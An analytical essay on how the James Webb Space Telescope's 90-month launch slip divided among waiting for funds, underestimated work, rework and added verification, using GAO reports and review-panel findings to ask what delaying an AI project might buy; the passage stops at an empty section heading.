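# Whether the James Webb Space Telescope's Delay Bought Reliability or Only Rework, and What That Implies for Delaying an AI Project

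## The telescope, how it was tested and how far its launch slipped

NASA built the James Webb Space Telescope, an infrared observatory, with the European and Canadian space agencies as the successor to the Hubble Space Telescope. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center managed the project, and the aerospace company Northrop Grumman was the main contractor. An Ariane 5 rocket launched the telescope from French Guiana on 25 December 2021, seven and a half years after the launch date NASA had committed to in 2009. The telescope cost roughly $10 billion and has worked well in orbit.

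The James Webb Space Telescope launched late and has worked well. The delay may be partly responsible for its reliability, but a project can also lose years to a lack of money or to fixing its own mistakes. The difference matters for AI because people who propose slowing down an AI project usually hope that the extra time will produce better safety assurance, meaning justified confidence, based on evidence others can examine, that a system will not cause serious harm. Whether it would depends on what people do with the time. Webb is a good case to study because its delay is well documented. From late 2011, Congress had the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), its auditor of federal spending, report on the project every year.

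### Too big for its rocket

Light from the first galaxies has stretched into the infrared by the time it reaches us. A warm telescope also emits infrared light, which would drown out the signal, so Webb had to be very cold. According to *The Design, Verification, and Performance of the James Webb Space Telescope* (Menzel, Davis and colleagues, 2023), the science required a mirror more than 6 metres across at a temperature below 55 kelvin (about −218 °C). The only reasonable way to get something that size so cold was to keep it in permanent shade and let its heat radiate into space. A sunshield of five thin plastic layers, about 15 by 21 metres, or roughly the size of a tennis court, provides the shade.

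The largest rocket nose cones then available were about 5 metres wide, so the engineers had to fold the observatory for launch and design it to unfold in space. The mirror, made of 18 segments, had two hinged wings. The sunshield was harder to unfold, because thin film and slack cable can drift, snag and tear in ways that a rigid arm cannot. *The James Webb Space Telescope Mission* (2023) lists 70 hinge assemblies, eight motors, 400 pulleys and 90 cables for unfolding the sunshield alone. The weight limit also ruled out many of the simpler, heavier designs that engineers would normally use.

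Many of these parts had no backup. A single-point failure is a part or step whose failure alone could end the mission. Menzel, Parrish and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons learned from systems engineering on the James Webb Space Telescope*, counted 344 of these, 295 of them in the unfolding. The other 49 were of kinds that most science missions carry. *The Science Performance of JWST as Characterized in Commissioning* (2022) gives a single set of propellant tanks and a single high-gain antenna as examples. Tom Young, who chaired an independent board that reviewed the project in 2018, told Congress in his *Testimony to the Committee on Science, Space and Technology* (2018) that the unfolding then had about 307 single-point failures, compared with 75 for the Mars landing of 2012.

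The telescope's parts had to be more reliable than those of most machines because so many of them had to work. Suppose that 295 items must all work, that they fail independently, and that each works 99.9% of the time. The chance that every one works is 0.999 to the power of 295, or about 74%. If each item works 99.99% of the time, the chance rises to about 97%. These reliability figures are illustrative, not NASA's.

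No one could go up and fix it, either. Hubble circles about 550 kilometres above the ground, where shuttle astronauts could reach it and replace its parts. Webb orbits a point about 1.5 million kilometres away, roughly four times as far as the Moon. No crew has travelled that distance, and Webb's final design made no provision for servicing. But the operators had more time than they would in a Mars landing, which is over in minutes. The review board noted, in the report that NASA (2018) published with its own reply, that the half-unfolded observatory was stable for long periods, so controllers could stop between steps and think. The unfolding began a six-month phase called commissioning, in which the team also cooled, focused and checked the observatory.

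### Testing in pieces

Verification means showing by test, inspection or analysis that a system meets its requirements. Spacecraft engineers prefer tests, and their rule, "test as you fly", is to test the system in the configuration and conditions in which it will operate. For an ordinary spacecraft, they shake the finished craft and blast it with sound, as the rocket will, and then run it in a thermal vacuum chamber, where pumps remove the air and cold walls reproduce the cold of space.

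Engineers could run the shaking and sound tests on Webb because it launched folded, but they could not run the rest. The open sunshield was too big for the existing chambers. Parts of the sunward side run at up to 400 kelvin, hotter than boiling water, while the mirror side stays below 55 kelvin, and no chamber could produce both temperatures at once around the unfolded observatory. A chamber would also have needed room for the rigs that hold up the moving parts, which were built to unfold in weightlessness. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021) reports that the project instead tested components in space-like conditions, practised the unfolding in ordinary air, and relied on analysis to connect the results.

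For the cold tests, engineers divided the observatory into two halves by temperature. The mirrors and instruments ran at their working temperature in a huge chamber in Houston. The spacecraft body and sunshield went into a Northrop Grumman chamber, folded up to fit. Nobody tested the full-size sunshield open in a cold vacuum. It would have nearly filled the chamber, and heat from the walls would have spoiled the measurement, so the team tested a one-third-scale model. They also built and tested a full-scale copy of the region where the two halves meet, through which heat was most likely to leak to the cold side.

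Engineers tested the unfolding in clean rooms, at room temperature and under gravity. Gravity limited what each test could show. The arms that carry the secondary mirror could unfold only with the telescope on its side, and the wings of the main mirror only with it upright. After workers joined the observatory's two halves in August 2019, it could stand only upright, so in the last round of tests the secondary mirror's arms made just the first small movement, which the engineers called a "flinch" test. No rig could support the sunshield's film, so it sagged, and the engineers compared its shape with the sag their models predicted.

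Webb's verification relied more on analysis than that of any earlier NASA observatory. Each team built a computer model of its part and corrected it against test data. A central group then combined these into models of the whole observatory, which predicted how it would behave in space. A full round of modeling took three to six months, and the project ran twelve during development. Menzel and colleagues count 6,893 requirements that the team had to verify for the observatory and its main parts, and more than 35,000 including smaller units.

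The same engineers acknowledge this method's weaknesses. A model represents the observatory as designed, so it will not include a connector that someone seated badly during final assembly. It can also miss unexpected behaviour where two separately tested parts meet. The engineers therefore added tests of the joined observatory, meant to catch bad workmanship and not to prove performance. Such tests are meant to reveal latent faults, which are defects in the built system that no test or inspection has yet found. The 2018 review board called these "embedded problems".

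More testing could not have removed all of the risk. Each full unfolding wore the sunshield, so the team had to limit the number of tests. After the last test, workers had to refold everything and reset all 178 release mechanisms, the latches that held the parts down for launch. Menzel and colleagues compare this to packing a parachute, where nobody can test the final packing except by jumping. Most of the latches also contained a device that works only once, so engineers could not test-fire the ones that flew. More time could have allowed better inspection of the final fold, with photographs, video and a second person checking, but not a test of it.

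### Counting the slip

Planners of large projects expect problems, especially during integration and test, when workers join finished parts and test them as larger and larger assemblies. On Webb, this phase had taken about ten years by 2021. Planners therefore include schedule reserve, which is extra time for problems not yet known. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2020) reports that the 2018 plan included 293 days of reserve, while Goddard's own rules called for about five months. The launch date moves only when problems use up more time than the reserve, so the number of months the launch slipped understates the amount of unplanned work.

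| Planned launch | When the date was set | Months after the 2009 baseline date |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 to 2011 | Early proposals | – |
| June 2014 | 2009 baseline | 0 |
| October 2018 | 2011 replan | 52 |
| Spring 2019 | 2017 | about 58 |
| May 2020 | March 2018 | 71 |
| March 2021 | June 2018 replan | 81 |
| October 2021 | July 2020 | 88 |
| 25 December 2021 | Actual launch | 90 |

NASA's baseline, its first formal commitment to a cost and a date, set the launch for June 2014. GAO counted 88 months of delay from then to October 2021. The 2011 replan moved the launch by 52 months, to October 2018. Postponements in 2017 and 2018 added 29 months, moving it to March 2021, and the July 2020 revision added 7 more, moving it to October 2021. The telescope launched about two months after that.

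The "decade" of delay that people often mention depends on the starting date. Webb launched ten to fourteen years later than the early proposals projected. But NASA had not yet approved the telescope's development when those projections were made, and the accompanying cost estimates ranged from $1 billion to $3.5 billion. The early dates were only hopes, so the 2009 baseline is the fairer starting point.

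A single decision in 2011 added the first 52 of the 88 months of delay. The workmanship errors that made headlines came to light in 2017 and 2018, so they cannot explain any of those 52 months.

### Where a lost month can go

A month of delay can go to one of four uses. The first is waiting for money. The work could proceed, but the year's funds have run out, so managers defer it to a later year. Webb's managers deferred work on the spacecraft body, which they considered low-risk, because of yearly limits on funding.

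With underestimated work, by contrast, people are busy throughout and only the plan is wrong. The sunshield's first test unfolding, for instance, took longer than scheduled, and later analysis showed that it would not get any quicker.

Rework means redoing or repairing work because someone did it wrong or damaged the hardware. For example, technicians cleaned Webb's thruster valves with an unsuitable solvent, so the valves had to be removed and repaired or replaced.

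The last of the four is added verification or margin, which covers tests, inspections and rehearsals beyond the original plan, and design changes that widen the gap between what a part must withstand and what it can withstand. It is the only one meant to make the finished system more reliable than planned.

Rework and added verification can overlap, though, because a test can reveal a fault whose repair makes the telescope more reliable. In November 2017, during the first unfolding test of the flight sunshield, a plastic clip released a cable too late, and the slack looped around the housing of a neighbouring cable and caught. Menzel and colleagues write that such a snag in space would have been a severe failure. Engineers added guards, resized the clips and rerouted cables. That time could be counted as rework, because the original design was faulty, or as verification, because the test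 found the fault.

Fixing the cables and fixing the valves both made the telescope safer than it would have been if launched with those faults. Compared with a project that made no new mistakes, however, only the cable repair was a gain, because the cable fault had been in the design from the start. The builders caused the solvent damage to the valves during the work, so repairing it only returned the valves to their earlier condition.

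People who followed or built the telescope have explained its delay in different ways, one of which is money and planning. GAO traces the early overruns to technical and management problems, the contractor's performance and too little money in reserve. On this view, much of the lost time was spent catching up with a plan that was unrealistic from the start.

Some of the delay may also have gone to rework. The Space Review, an online magazine about spaceflight, reported Young's estimate that human errors had delayed the project by 18 months and added $600 million to its cost. Those 18 months would be well over half of the 29 months of delay added by 2018.

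The third answer, reliability, comes from the telescope's own engineers. Menzel and colleagues write that "the effective use of the delays" late in the project led to better simulators at the operations centre, which exposed software faults before launch. They also say the team used the 2020 pandemic slowdown to carry out in-depth reviews and rehearse its response to emergencies, and that the smooth commissioning showed how valuable that time had been.

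## 1996 to 2011: time lost to missing money and an unrealistic plan

Menzel and colleagues date NASA's first review of the mission to 1996 and its first design contracts to 1998. NASA chose the main contractor in 2002 but did not approve the telescope's full development until July 2008. Within two years, costs had grown so much that Senator Barbara Mikulski, who chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget, asked for an independent investigation. The investigators' report is the main evidence for what caused the 52-month delay of 2011.

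The Independent Comprehensive Review Panel (2010) had seven members, most of them experienced managers of space projects. Its chair, John Casani of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had run the Voyager, Galileo and Cassini missions. Mikulski wanted to know whether the causes of the delay were technical, managerial or budgetary, and the lowest cost and earliest date at which NASA could launch. The panel had about two months to review the project's data and earlier studies and to interview people from NASA, its contractors, the White House and Congress. It held 66 interviews, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

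The panel concluded that the problems were "associated with budgeting and program management, not technical performance". In his covering letter, Casani (2010) wrote that there was no reason to doubt the design or the team's ability to deliver a good telescope. The panel also found that the instruments Goddard managed had overrun by a similar percentage to the work of Northrop Grumman, which many people at NASA blamed for the problems.

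### Ten technologies

Earlier NASA projects had begun construction with unproven technology, which raised their costs and delayed them, so Webb's managers tried to prove theirs first. *James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) Technology Discussion For APPEL Forum* (Decker, 2008) lists ten technologies the mission needed that nobody had yet developed far enough. They were two kinds of infrared detector, a chip for reading detectors in the cold, a cooler, arrays of tiny shutters, a heat switch, the sunshield's coated film, a method for aligning the mirror segments, the mirror, and the structure behind it.

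Each had to reach level 6 on NASA's nine-level scale of technology readiness, which means that a representative model or prototype has worked in a relevant environment, on the ground or in space. Three companies developed competing mirror designs from 2000, and NASA chose beryllium in 2003, but engineers still had to show that a complete segment could survive the forces of launch. They built one-sixth of the structure behind the mirror and tested whether it kept its shape as the temperature changed, and whether their models predicted the movement. They developed the alignment method on a one-sixth-scale working model of the telescope. The cooler had to bring one instrument's detectors to about 6 kelvin, with the compressor more than 10 metres away. The best earlier coolers for that temperature needed about 100 times as much power for the same cooling.

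An independent team examined all ten technologies in January 2007 and reported in April that every one had reached level 6. According to the announcement, *New Technologies for James Webb Space Telescope Approved Early* (2007), this was more than a year ahead of schedule. It was early only because a 2006 replan had moved NASA's decision on full development from January 2007 to July 2008, while the project kept the old date for the technology.

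The panel put the cost of this preliminary phase at more than $1.5 billion over more than six years. That was unusually high, but the panel judged the money well spent. It also warned that a level 6 technology still needs a lot of engineering before it can fly. The list included the sunshield's film but omitted the mechanism for unfolding it, where engineers found the snagged cable in 2017.

A shortage of money was already slowing the work in these years, so even the most productive part of the early period included some waiting. Garth Illingworth, the astronomer on the panel, later told Congress that between 2005 and 2008 the project worked in a "go as you can pay" mode, with few reserves (Illingworth 2011, *The Next Great Observatory*).

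### The 2008 budget

When NASA approved full development in July 2008, its leaders believed they had a 70% chance of launching by June 2014 for nearly $5 billion. The panel concluded that the project had had no chance of meeting either its schedule or its budget.

The project had not built its budget by estimating each piece of remaining work and adding up the results, something it had not done with its main contractor since 2002. Instead, its figures matched the budget request that the White House had published in February 2008. They also left out what the project called threats, which were tasks that had come up during development and were in neither the plan nor the budget. As a result, the budget showed spending peaking in 2008, falling by 16% in 2009 and standing 58% lower by 2011. On most projects, spending keeps rising at this stage because building and testing cost more than design.

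NASA's senior managers suspected the figures were too low. They moved the launch date from June 2013 to June 2014 and added reserve money, but put most of the reserve in the later years. The table shows the panel's figures in millions of dollars by US fiscal year, which begins in October of the previous calendar year.

| | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved funding | 439 | 429 | 365 | 304 | 260 |
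| Project's own budget | 376 | 313 | 191 | 156 | 135 |
| Reserve | 63 | 116 | 174 | 148 | 125 |
| Reserve as share of project's budget | 17% | 37% | 91% | 95% | 93% |

Goddard required a reserve of at least 25% every year. The project fell short in 2009, one of the years when it expected to spend the most. The later reserves look generous only because the project's own figures for those years were so low.

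The panel measured the error by adding the cost threats known in 2008 and a 25% reserve to the project's budget, then comparing the total with the approved funding. The project was short by $123 million in 2008, $57 million in 2009 and $34 million in 2010, and by $341 million over the whole period to launch. NASA's independent cost analysts had given the approval review an estimate $643 million higher than the funding NASA went on to approve.

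According to Illingworth, the extra reserve came so late because the President's 2008 budget request contained too little reserve for Webb and limited how much NASA could add in the near term. Managers could change the budgets for later years more easily, but reserve added then would come too late to prevent the damage.

### How deferred work grows

If there is money in reserve when something goes wrong, managers pay for the repair and other work continues. Without a reserve, they take the money from a less urgent task and postpone that task until the next year. This keeps the project within its yearly limit, but other teams may need the result of the postponed task, and they have to wait or work around the gap while the project keeps paying them. The postponed task also adds to the next year's costs, which leaves less money for that year's problems, so managers defer more work.

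The panel said deferred work eventually costs two to three times its original cost. Illingworth says this ratio is well established from the experience of managers of large technical projects. Neither derives it from Webb's accounts, so it is best treated as a rule of thumb.

In 2008, the project spent nearly $70 million more than its managers had projected at the approval review, but still deferred $50 million to $70 million of planned work to 2009. At its original price, that work would have used most or all of the $63 million reserve for 2009, leaving little or nothing for new problems. If deferral doubled or tripled its cost, the work would eventually have cost $100 million to $210 million. The panel thought that a 25% reserve throughout 2008 would probably have made the deferral unnecessary.

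NASA kept adding money. SpaceNews reported that NASA gave Webb $75 million of economic stimulus funds in 2009 to prevent layoffs at the contractors. But each addition went toward problems that had already come up, and by the time it arrived there were new ones. The project received a "red" rating on cost in reports to headquarters for seven of the nine quarters after approval. NASA's leaders took this to mean that the contractor was failing to control its costs, but the whole estimate was wrong.

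The managers also had a reason to tolerate deferring work. Webb took about 40% of the NASA astrophysics division's budget, and funding it fully might have meant taking money from the division's other missions. The panel said the division should have either moved the money or told its superiors that its plans did not fit its budget, but the division did neither. Casani told Spaceflight Now that there was "just not enough money in the budget" for the work.

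### More tests, then fewer

In spring 2010, the project was still considering more testing. The Standing Review Board, a group of outside experts that reviewed Webb at major milestones, recommended three to four more months of tests on the assembled telescope and extra tests on parts of the sunshield. Webb's project manager, Phil Sabelhaus, told SpaceNews that the board liked the planned tests but thought "we ought to do more". The extra tests could have caused a short delay, moving the launch to October 2014.

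By August, the advice had changed. The Test Assessment Team, which Casani also chaired, proposed cutting the remaining cold and optical testing at Goddard from 14 months to 10. It proposed cutting the testing at Johnson Space Center in Houston from 167 days to 90. (The Houston test took about 100 days when engineers finally ran it in 2017.)

Casani's panel endorsed the cuts to testing because, although they would make NASA less able to predict exactly how well the telescope would perform, the panel did not think they would make it any less confident that the performance would be acceptable. The team also wanted to reorder the tests so that critical faults would show up as early as possible, leaving time to open the chamber, make repairs, cool the telescope and test it again. A shorter programme in a better order might therefore catch serious faults more reliably than a long one that left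 no time for a second attempt.

The argument is reasonable, but schedule pressure probably made it more attractive. The panel estimated that each year of delay would cost about $300 million. At that rate, cutting 77 days in Houston would have saved about $63 million, if those days would otherwise have delayed the launch. The panel also acknowledged a significant risk, which it could not easily quantify, that testing would uncover problems threatening the mission. NASA nevertheless built the cuts into its 2011 plan, and it did not restore the longer tests even with a launch more than four years later.

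### The spacecraft half

Managers had kept deferring work on the spacecraft, so by October 2010 engineers had done little of it, and the detailed design review was still months away. The panel thought managers had again put off work to fit the budget, although managers said they were dealing with the hardest technology first, which is a sensible way to reduce risk. The panel warned that the spacecraft's designers would have to work around any heat, vibration or mechanical problems left by the parts already finished.

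The later record fits this warning. In a 2018 summary republished by the news site SpaceRef, GAO attributed the 2017 postponement mainly to spacecraft parts that took longer to integrate than planned. But other things had happened in the seven years between. The early deferral cannot explain, for example, why technicians chose the wrong solvent for the thruster valves.

It does help explain why such mistakes delayed the launch. Rick Howard, who directed the Webb program at NASA headquarters, presented the new schedule in July 2011. *James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) Program Status and Replan* (Howard, 2011) shows 43 months between the mirror segments' final cold tests and their installation on the telescope. The spacecraft and sunshield, which were the least finished because work on them had been deferred, had only four months of slack before workers were due to join them. The mirror team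 could have lost a year to a mistake and still delivered on time, but the spacecraft team could not.

### From June 2014 to October 2018

The panel estimated that NASA could launch in September 2015 at the earliest, 15 months after the baseline date. It attributed the delay largely to inadequate reserves and the deferrals that followed. Even the September 2015 date depended on quick funding of $710 million in 2011 and $640 million in 2012. The project team told the panel that if NASA capped yearly funding instead, the launch would slip to 2017, 2018 or later.

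NASA did not find the money. Howard's planners had to assume $471 million for 2011 and $375 million for 2012, about $500 million less than the panel had asked for over the two years. Howard marked only one of the panel's 22 recommendations "NOT DONE", which was to pay for all the deferred work in 2011. The launch date moved another 37 months, to October 2018. Illingworth told Congress that the missing funds clearly explained the delay.

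Some of those 37 months were spent waiting. Besides the 43 months for the mirrors, the schedule had 31 months between the end of the instruments' joint tests and their next tests with the telescope, though engineers would use part of that time to install new detectors. Howard worried that skilled people would leave during the quiet periods and that parts would age in storage, either of which could make a telescope less reliable.

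But more money might not have recovered all 37 months. The panel had made its estimate quickly, called it a lower bound and warned that unlikely but serious failures could add a year. NASA's 2011 plan was based on a full estimate, which the 2008 budget had lacked, and included 13 months of schedule reserve. So part of the launch delay from 2015 to 2018 corrected an estimate that was still too optimistic. The forecast of a 2017 or 2018 launch under capped funding also came from the project, which stood to gain from a larger budget.

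Most of the 52 months therefore went to two of the four uses of lost time, waiting for money and doing work that the plan had underestimated. The evidence for this is strong, because the panel did not list damaged or badly made hardware among the root causes, and NASA shortened the main cold tests. How much time went to each is much less certain, because nobody calculated when Webb would have launched with a realistic plan and all the money it needed.

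## 2011 to 2017: time in reserve and the long cold tests

While NASA was working out its 2011 plan, Congress came close to cancelling the telescope. On 7 July 2011, a House subcommittee proposed a budget of zero, according to *The James Webb Space Telescope Mission*. Congress restored the funding late that year but capped development spending at $8 billion. NASA's plan set the launch for October 2018 and put the telescope's lifetime cost, including operations, at $8.835 billion. It included 13 months of schedule reserve, which grew to 14 by June 2012 because engineers had finished some of the optics work early.

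NASA calculated a 66% chance of meeting both the cost and the date, slightly below its usual standard of 70%. GAO questioned that figure in its first yearly report, in December 2012. The schedule behind it contained tasks lasting 1,000 days or more, so the auditors could not tell which risks NASA had applied to which work. GAO also worried about how the 14 months of reserve were distributed. Project officials expected the first two of Webb's five integration and test phases to use up 7 months. That left at most 7 months for the last three phases, when the largest assemblies would be joined for the first time.

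### How the reserve ran out

In January 2014, GAO still counted 14 months of reserve. The reserve had fallen to 11 months by that December and to 8.75 a year later. GAO put it at 6 months in December 2016, and the project used up the rest in 2017.

Each large part of the telescope also had its own reserve of time, and the part with the least left determined how much the whole project had. The instruments started with 26 months and had used 18 by the end of 2012. In July 2011, for example, engineers found three cracks in the structure holding the optics of the European-built spectrograph, and the instrument had to be reassembled around a spare structure. Engineers also had to correct poor soldering in the main camera's electronics. Both instruments were expected to arrive at least 11 months late.

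The project also used reserve on badly made or mishandled parts. Northrop Grumman made a large composite panel for the sunshield's support structure, found it too weak, and traced the weakness to moisture absorbed during manufacture. According to GAO, the investigation and replacement used 1.75 months of the whole project's reserve. A supplier then used the wrong tools on the 76 wiring harnesses for the mirrors and damaged most of them. Nobody noticed until technicians had installed some, and the telescope's own schedule lost about two months. In October 2015, workers damaged a piece of the sunshield's unfolding arms beyond repair while vacuum-sealing it for shipment.

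Northrop Grumman's assembly plan had workers doing several jobs inside the spacecraft body at once, but they had to do them one at a time because of safety and limited access. This and other problems, including a propellant tank that needed redesign, used up about three months of the spacecraft's schedule reserve in 2015.

Managers could not have listed most of these problems in advance. GAO found that almost 70% of the reserve money spent since 2011 had gone on things that the budget system had not identified as threats. Until September 2017, the reserve kept such surprises from moving the launch date.

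### Detectors that decayed in storage

The best evidence that time made Webb more reliable comes from its near-infrared detectors. Three of the four instruments and the guide camera needed 15 of them in total. Teledyne made them in 2007 and 2008.

Each pixel in such a detector has a light-sensitive layer of mercury, cadmium and tellurium. A tiny bump of indium connects this layer to a silicon chip that reads the signal, and a gold contact sits where the bump meets the pixel. Indium and gold react, so a thin barrier layer is supposed to keep them apart. NASA's *Detector Degradation Failure Review Board (DD-FRB) Executive Summary* (2011) traced the decay to a flaw in the design of this barrier, which was either porous or too thin where it passed over a step in the surface. Indium got through and formed a compound with the gold. This compound takes up more room than the original metals and can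 strain or crack the pixel. Indium could then move into the light-sensitive layer.

A damaged pixel leaks current, so it registers a signal even in the dark. The affected pixels' dark signal rose about tenfold, to between 0.1 and 60 electrons per second. That is a serious fault in an instrument built to collect faint light over long exposures.

The instrument teams found the problem in 2010, when new test data showed more bad pixels than before. *JWST near-infrared detector degradation* (Rauscher, Stahle and colleagues, 2012) describes how the detectors had been decaying in storage at room temperature. Investigators cut through individual pixels with an ion beam, examined them under an electron microscope and identified the compound from its X-rays. One detector developed more bad pixels after 12 hours at 50 °C, which fits a process that heat speeds up. Eight of the eleven tested detectors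 that were sensitive to longer wavelengths had degraded, as had two of the thirteen others.

The fault was also present in pixels that still worked. Investigators examined 15 pixels in one detector, some degraded and some not, and found the compound in all of them. They also found it in a sample chip made with another detector that had so far shown no decay. Because the fault was latent, a performance test soon after delivery would probably have missed it.

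Teledyne already had a better barrier, developed for another use, and the improved detectors qualified for flight in early 2012. Making a set took about 30 months. NASA had set aside roughly $42 million and 15 months of schedule reserve for the replacement in its 2011 plan, but kept the option of flying the old detectors if they decayed slowly enough. Meanwhile, the project stored its flight spares cold to slow the decay.

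Replacement carried its own risk, because technicians had to take instruments out of their shared frame and open them up. They did much of this after the instruments' second joint cold test, in 2014. *The Near-Infrared Spectrograph (NIRSpec) on the James Webb Space Telescope* (2022) reports that the European spectrograph received new detectors together with a new set of microshutters, the tiny doors that select which objects it observes. Some of the old shutters had failed to close in tests. The new detectors also performed better, which Rauscher (2014) attributes to the improved barrier and other design changes that Teledyne had made over the years.

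### Would an earlier launch have carried them?

A launch before 2010 was hardly realistic, because Teledyne finished making the flawed detectors only in 2008 and the rest of the telescope was years from ready. If Webb had launched that early, it would probably have carried those detectors without anyone knowing they were flawed.

The June 2014 launch date is a better test. The teams noticed the decay in 2010, before NASA had moved that date, so they found the fault without the 52-month delay, but they needed more time to fix it. Thirty months from early 2012 runs to the second half of 2014, and the new detectors then had to go into the instruments and through another cold test. NASA would have had to either launch in June 2014 with the best of the old detectors and accept the risk, or postpone the launch anyway.

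The telescope would not have been ready to launch in September 2015, the earliest date the 2010 panel thought possible, at the pace the work went. The third cold test of the instruments had not begun by then. More money might have sped up some of the work, but not necessarily the 30 months of manufacturing.

The delay allowed time to make new detectors, but it also increased the need for them, because the existing ones deteriorated in storage at room temperature. An earlier launch would have put them sooner into the cold of space, where the decay would probably have slowed. The delay still looks like a gain overall, because the plan had always required the detectors to survive several years at room temperature before launch, and many of the existing ones could not.

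### Three cold tests of the instruments

The team originally planned two cold tests of the four instruments in their shared frame. It added a third, costing about $2 million, because of the detectors. The table also lists the two main tests done after workers joined the instruments to the mirrors to make the telescope half.

| Test | When | What engineers tested | Planned or added |
|---|---|---|---|
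| First instrument cold test | August to November 2013 | Two of the four instruments | Planned |
| Second instrument cold test | June to October 2014 | All four instruments | Planned |
| Third instrument cold test | Began about October 2015; planned for 3.5 months | All four, with the detectors that would fly | Added |
| Vibration test | December 2016 | Telescope half | Planned |
| Houston cold test | 2017, about 100 days | Telescope half | Planned |

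The first test started six months late because the chamber was not available and a radiator for the wiring had not arrived. The team ran it with two instruments missing, mainly to try out the test procedures and equipment. The federal government shut down in October 2013, and the team ended the test with some work undone. It moved that work to the second test, which ran without technical disruption.

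Only the third test could confirm the performance of the instruments as they would fly. Before it began, testing had shown that the flexible straps meant to carry heat away from the instruments did not work as expected. Engineers traced the problem to the straps' design, then redesigned and reinstalled them. This and other problems delayed the third test by three months. Planned testing caught the strap fault, which would also have been present in a telescope that launched on time.

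Tests and reviews of smaller parts found similar faults. In January 2014, a design review raised a concern about the mechanisms that hold the spacecraft and telescope together during launch and then release them. The mechanisms released with too much shock, and their failure would end the mission. Engineers changed the design, but tests of the new version suggested that it might release too early. Engineers also redesigned the devices that held the sunshield's film in place, because they shed small metal particles when they opened. These were ordinary results of testing that the project would have done on any schedule, but the reserve gave engineers time to act on them.

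### Shaking and cooling the telescope half

In December 2016, an anomaly appeared during the vibration test of the telescope half. GAO lists it among the technical problems that used up the last of the schedule reserve in 2017. The test had always been in the plan, so the time spent investigating the anomaly was part of the time needed for planned verification, even though nobody had scheduled the investigation.

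The cold test in Houston was more important and harder to repeat. It was the first time the mirrors and instruments had operated together at their working temperature. GAO had warned since 2012 that a serious fault in this test could use up all three months of reserve for the phase. Engineers would have to warm the chamber slowly, take out the telescope, fix it and begin the three-month test again.

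The team therefore tested the test equipment first. In 2015, it ran two of three planned rehearsals with a replica of the telescope that carried two of the 18 mirror segments. Extra checks of the chamber revealed a leak, which GAO said would have had major effects if nobody had found it before the real test. The rehearsals made it more likely that the one long test would run to the end and give results engineers could trust, though they could not improve the telescope itself.

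The 2017 test lasted about as long as the shortened version that reviewers had proposed in 2010. After the telescope came out of the chamber, the team checked again that it worked at room temperature and practised unfolding a radiator behind the instruments. NASA (2018) listed both tasks as complete the following July.

### A late cooler and fewer tests

The cooler for the mid-infrared instrument was one of the ten technologies NASA declared ready in 2007. Three years later, engineers found that one of its valves leaked too much. Northrop Grumman, which was building the cooler for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), redesigned the valve, but the new one leaked too. A key component was also performing about 30% worse than in earlier tests of the technology. GAO found that both organisations had been so occupied with the valve that they paid less attention to cooling performance.

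Northrop Grumman expanded the cooler team from 40 people to about 110, and the contract's value rose by about 120% between March 2012 and August 2013. Even so, the schedule kept slipping, partly because the design was still immature and partly because of mistakes. After an employee did unauthorised work on one compressor, the company stopped work on it for three weeks to check for contamination, but found none. A separate manufacturing error delayed the work by another three weeks, and the company had not allowed enough time to bake moisture out of the hardware.

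The cooler's last main component reached JPL in July 2015, about 18 months late. The spacecraft would not need the cooler until August 2016 and other teams could keep working, so the launch did not slip by 18 months. But the delay left less time for testing. JPL cut three of its 40 planned weeks of tests, which it considered redundant or low in priority, and the project moved several other tests from the flight cooler to a spare.

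JPL wanted to keep 12 weeks in reserve in case a test failed and had to start again, much as reviewers had argued when they recommended shortening the Houston test. NASA also considered the risk from the missing tests low. Test specialists who spoke to GAO were less comfortable, since a fault missed by an early test tends to appear later, when it takes longer to fix. Either way, a project can run 18 months late on a part and still test it less than planned.

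### Paying for cost and schedule

NASA also changed what it would pay Northrop Grumman for. The main contract had included a $56 million incentive that depended on the telescope's performance in orbit. In December 2013, the two sides replaced it with award fees, which NASA officials grant at intervals during development according to their judgement of the contractor's work. This brought the total available award fees to almost $250 million. Northrop Grumman could earn a further $6 million for three early deliveries: the telescope in April 2016, the tested spacecraft and sunshield in September 2017, and the complete observatory in September 2018.

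NASA and Northrop Grumman officials told GAO that the old incentive would have rewarded the company for exceeding the technical requirements. NASA wanted more freedom to make the company put cost and schedule first. It had a strong reason to want this, since its spending was capped and Congress had nearly cancelled the project.

After the change, award fees still depended partly on meeting the technical requirements, and a telescope can be reliable without exceeding them. NASA could also revise the fees in a final evaluation, although GAO criticised it for not setting clear criteria for one. But the company now had less to gain directly from how the telescope worked in space and more to gain from meeting deadlines on the ground. An engineer who wanted an extra month to widen a margin would have found it harder to justify the delay. GAO found that contractors responded to the fees, citing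 improvements in Northrop Grumman's communications. There is no evidence that the change caused any particular mistake.

### Four uses of the same six years

The period is hard to divide by month because different teams used the same months differently. The mirror segments were complete by December 2011 but then waited years to be installed, mostly because money had been short in earlier years. The 2013 government shutdown added a little to the wait.

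Underestimated work took up much of the cooler's 18 months and some of the spacecraft's lost time. The weak panel, the damaged wiring, the ruined sunshield part and the errors on the compressors required rework. Underestimated work and rework together probably account for most of the 14 months of reserve, although GAO did not break down the total by cause.

The clear additions to verification were the third cold test of the instruments and the extra checks of the Houston chamber. The new detectors were also a gain, because they repaired a fault that had been in the design from the start. The fixes to the heat straps and release mechanisms were gains of the same kind, though tests and reviews already in the plan had exposed those problems. The detectors were the largest gain of the period, and NASA had time to replace them mainly because it had lacked the money to launch sooner.

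## 2017 to mid-2018: solvent, wiring, torn sunshield and loose fasteners

In September 2017, with no schedule reserve left, NASA moved the launch from October 2018 to between March and June 2019. That December, Thomas Zurbuchen, who headed NASA's science directorate, blamed slow integration and testing of the sunshield and spacecraft body at Northrop Grumman, SpaceNews reported. He told Congress that no specific technical problem had caused the delay. The new dates gave the project up to four months of reserve, but managers soon found that the sunshield alone would need several months. In February 2018, GAO counted 1.5 months of reserve and expected another delay. NASA announced two more by the end of June, which moved the launch to March 2021.

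Much of this delay came from mistakes that would have cost little on another project, or on Webb a few years earlier. In *Written Statement by Wes Bush* (2018), Northrop Grumman's chief executive told Congress that the teams had once worked on many parts at the same time, but by 2018 only a single path of integration and testing remained. A mistake that stopped one job on that path therefore stopped nearly everything behind it, while NASA went on paying the workforce.

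### Excess voltage

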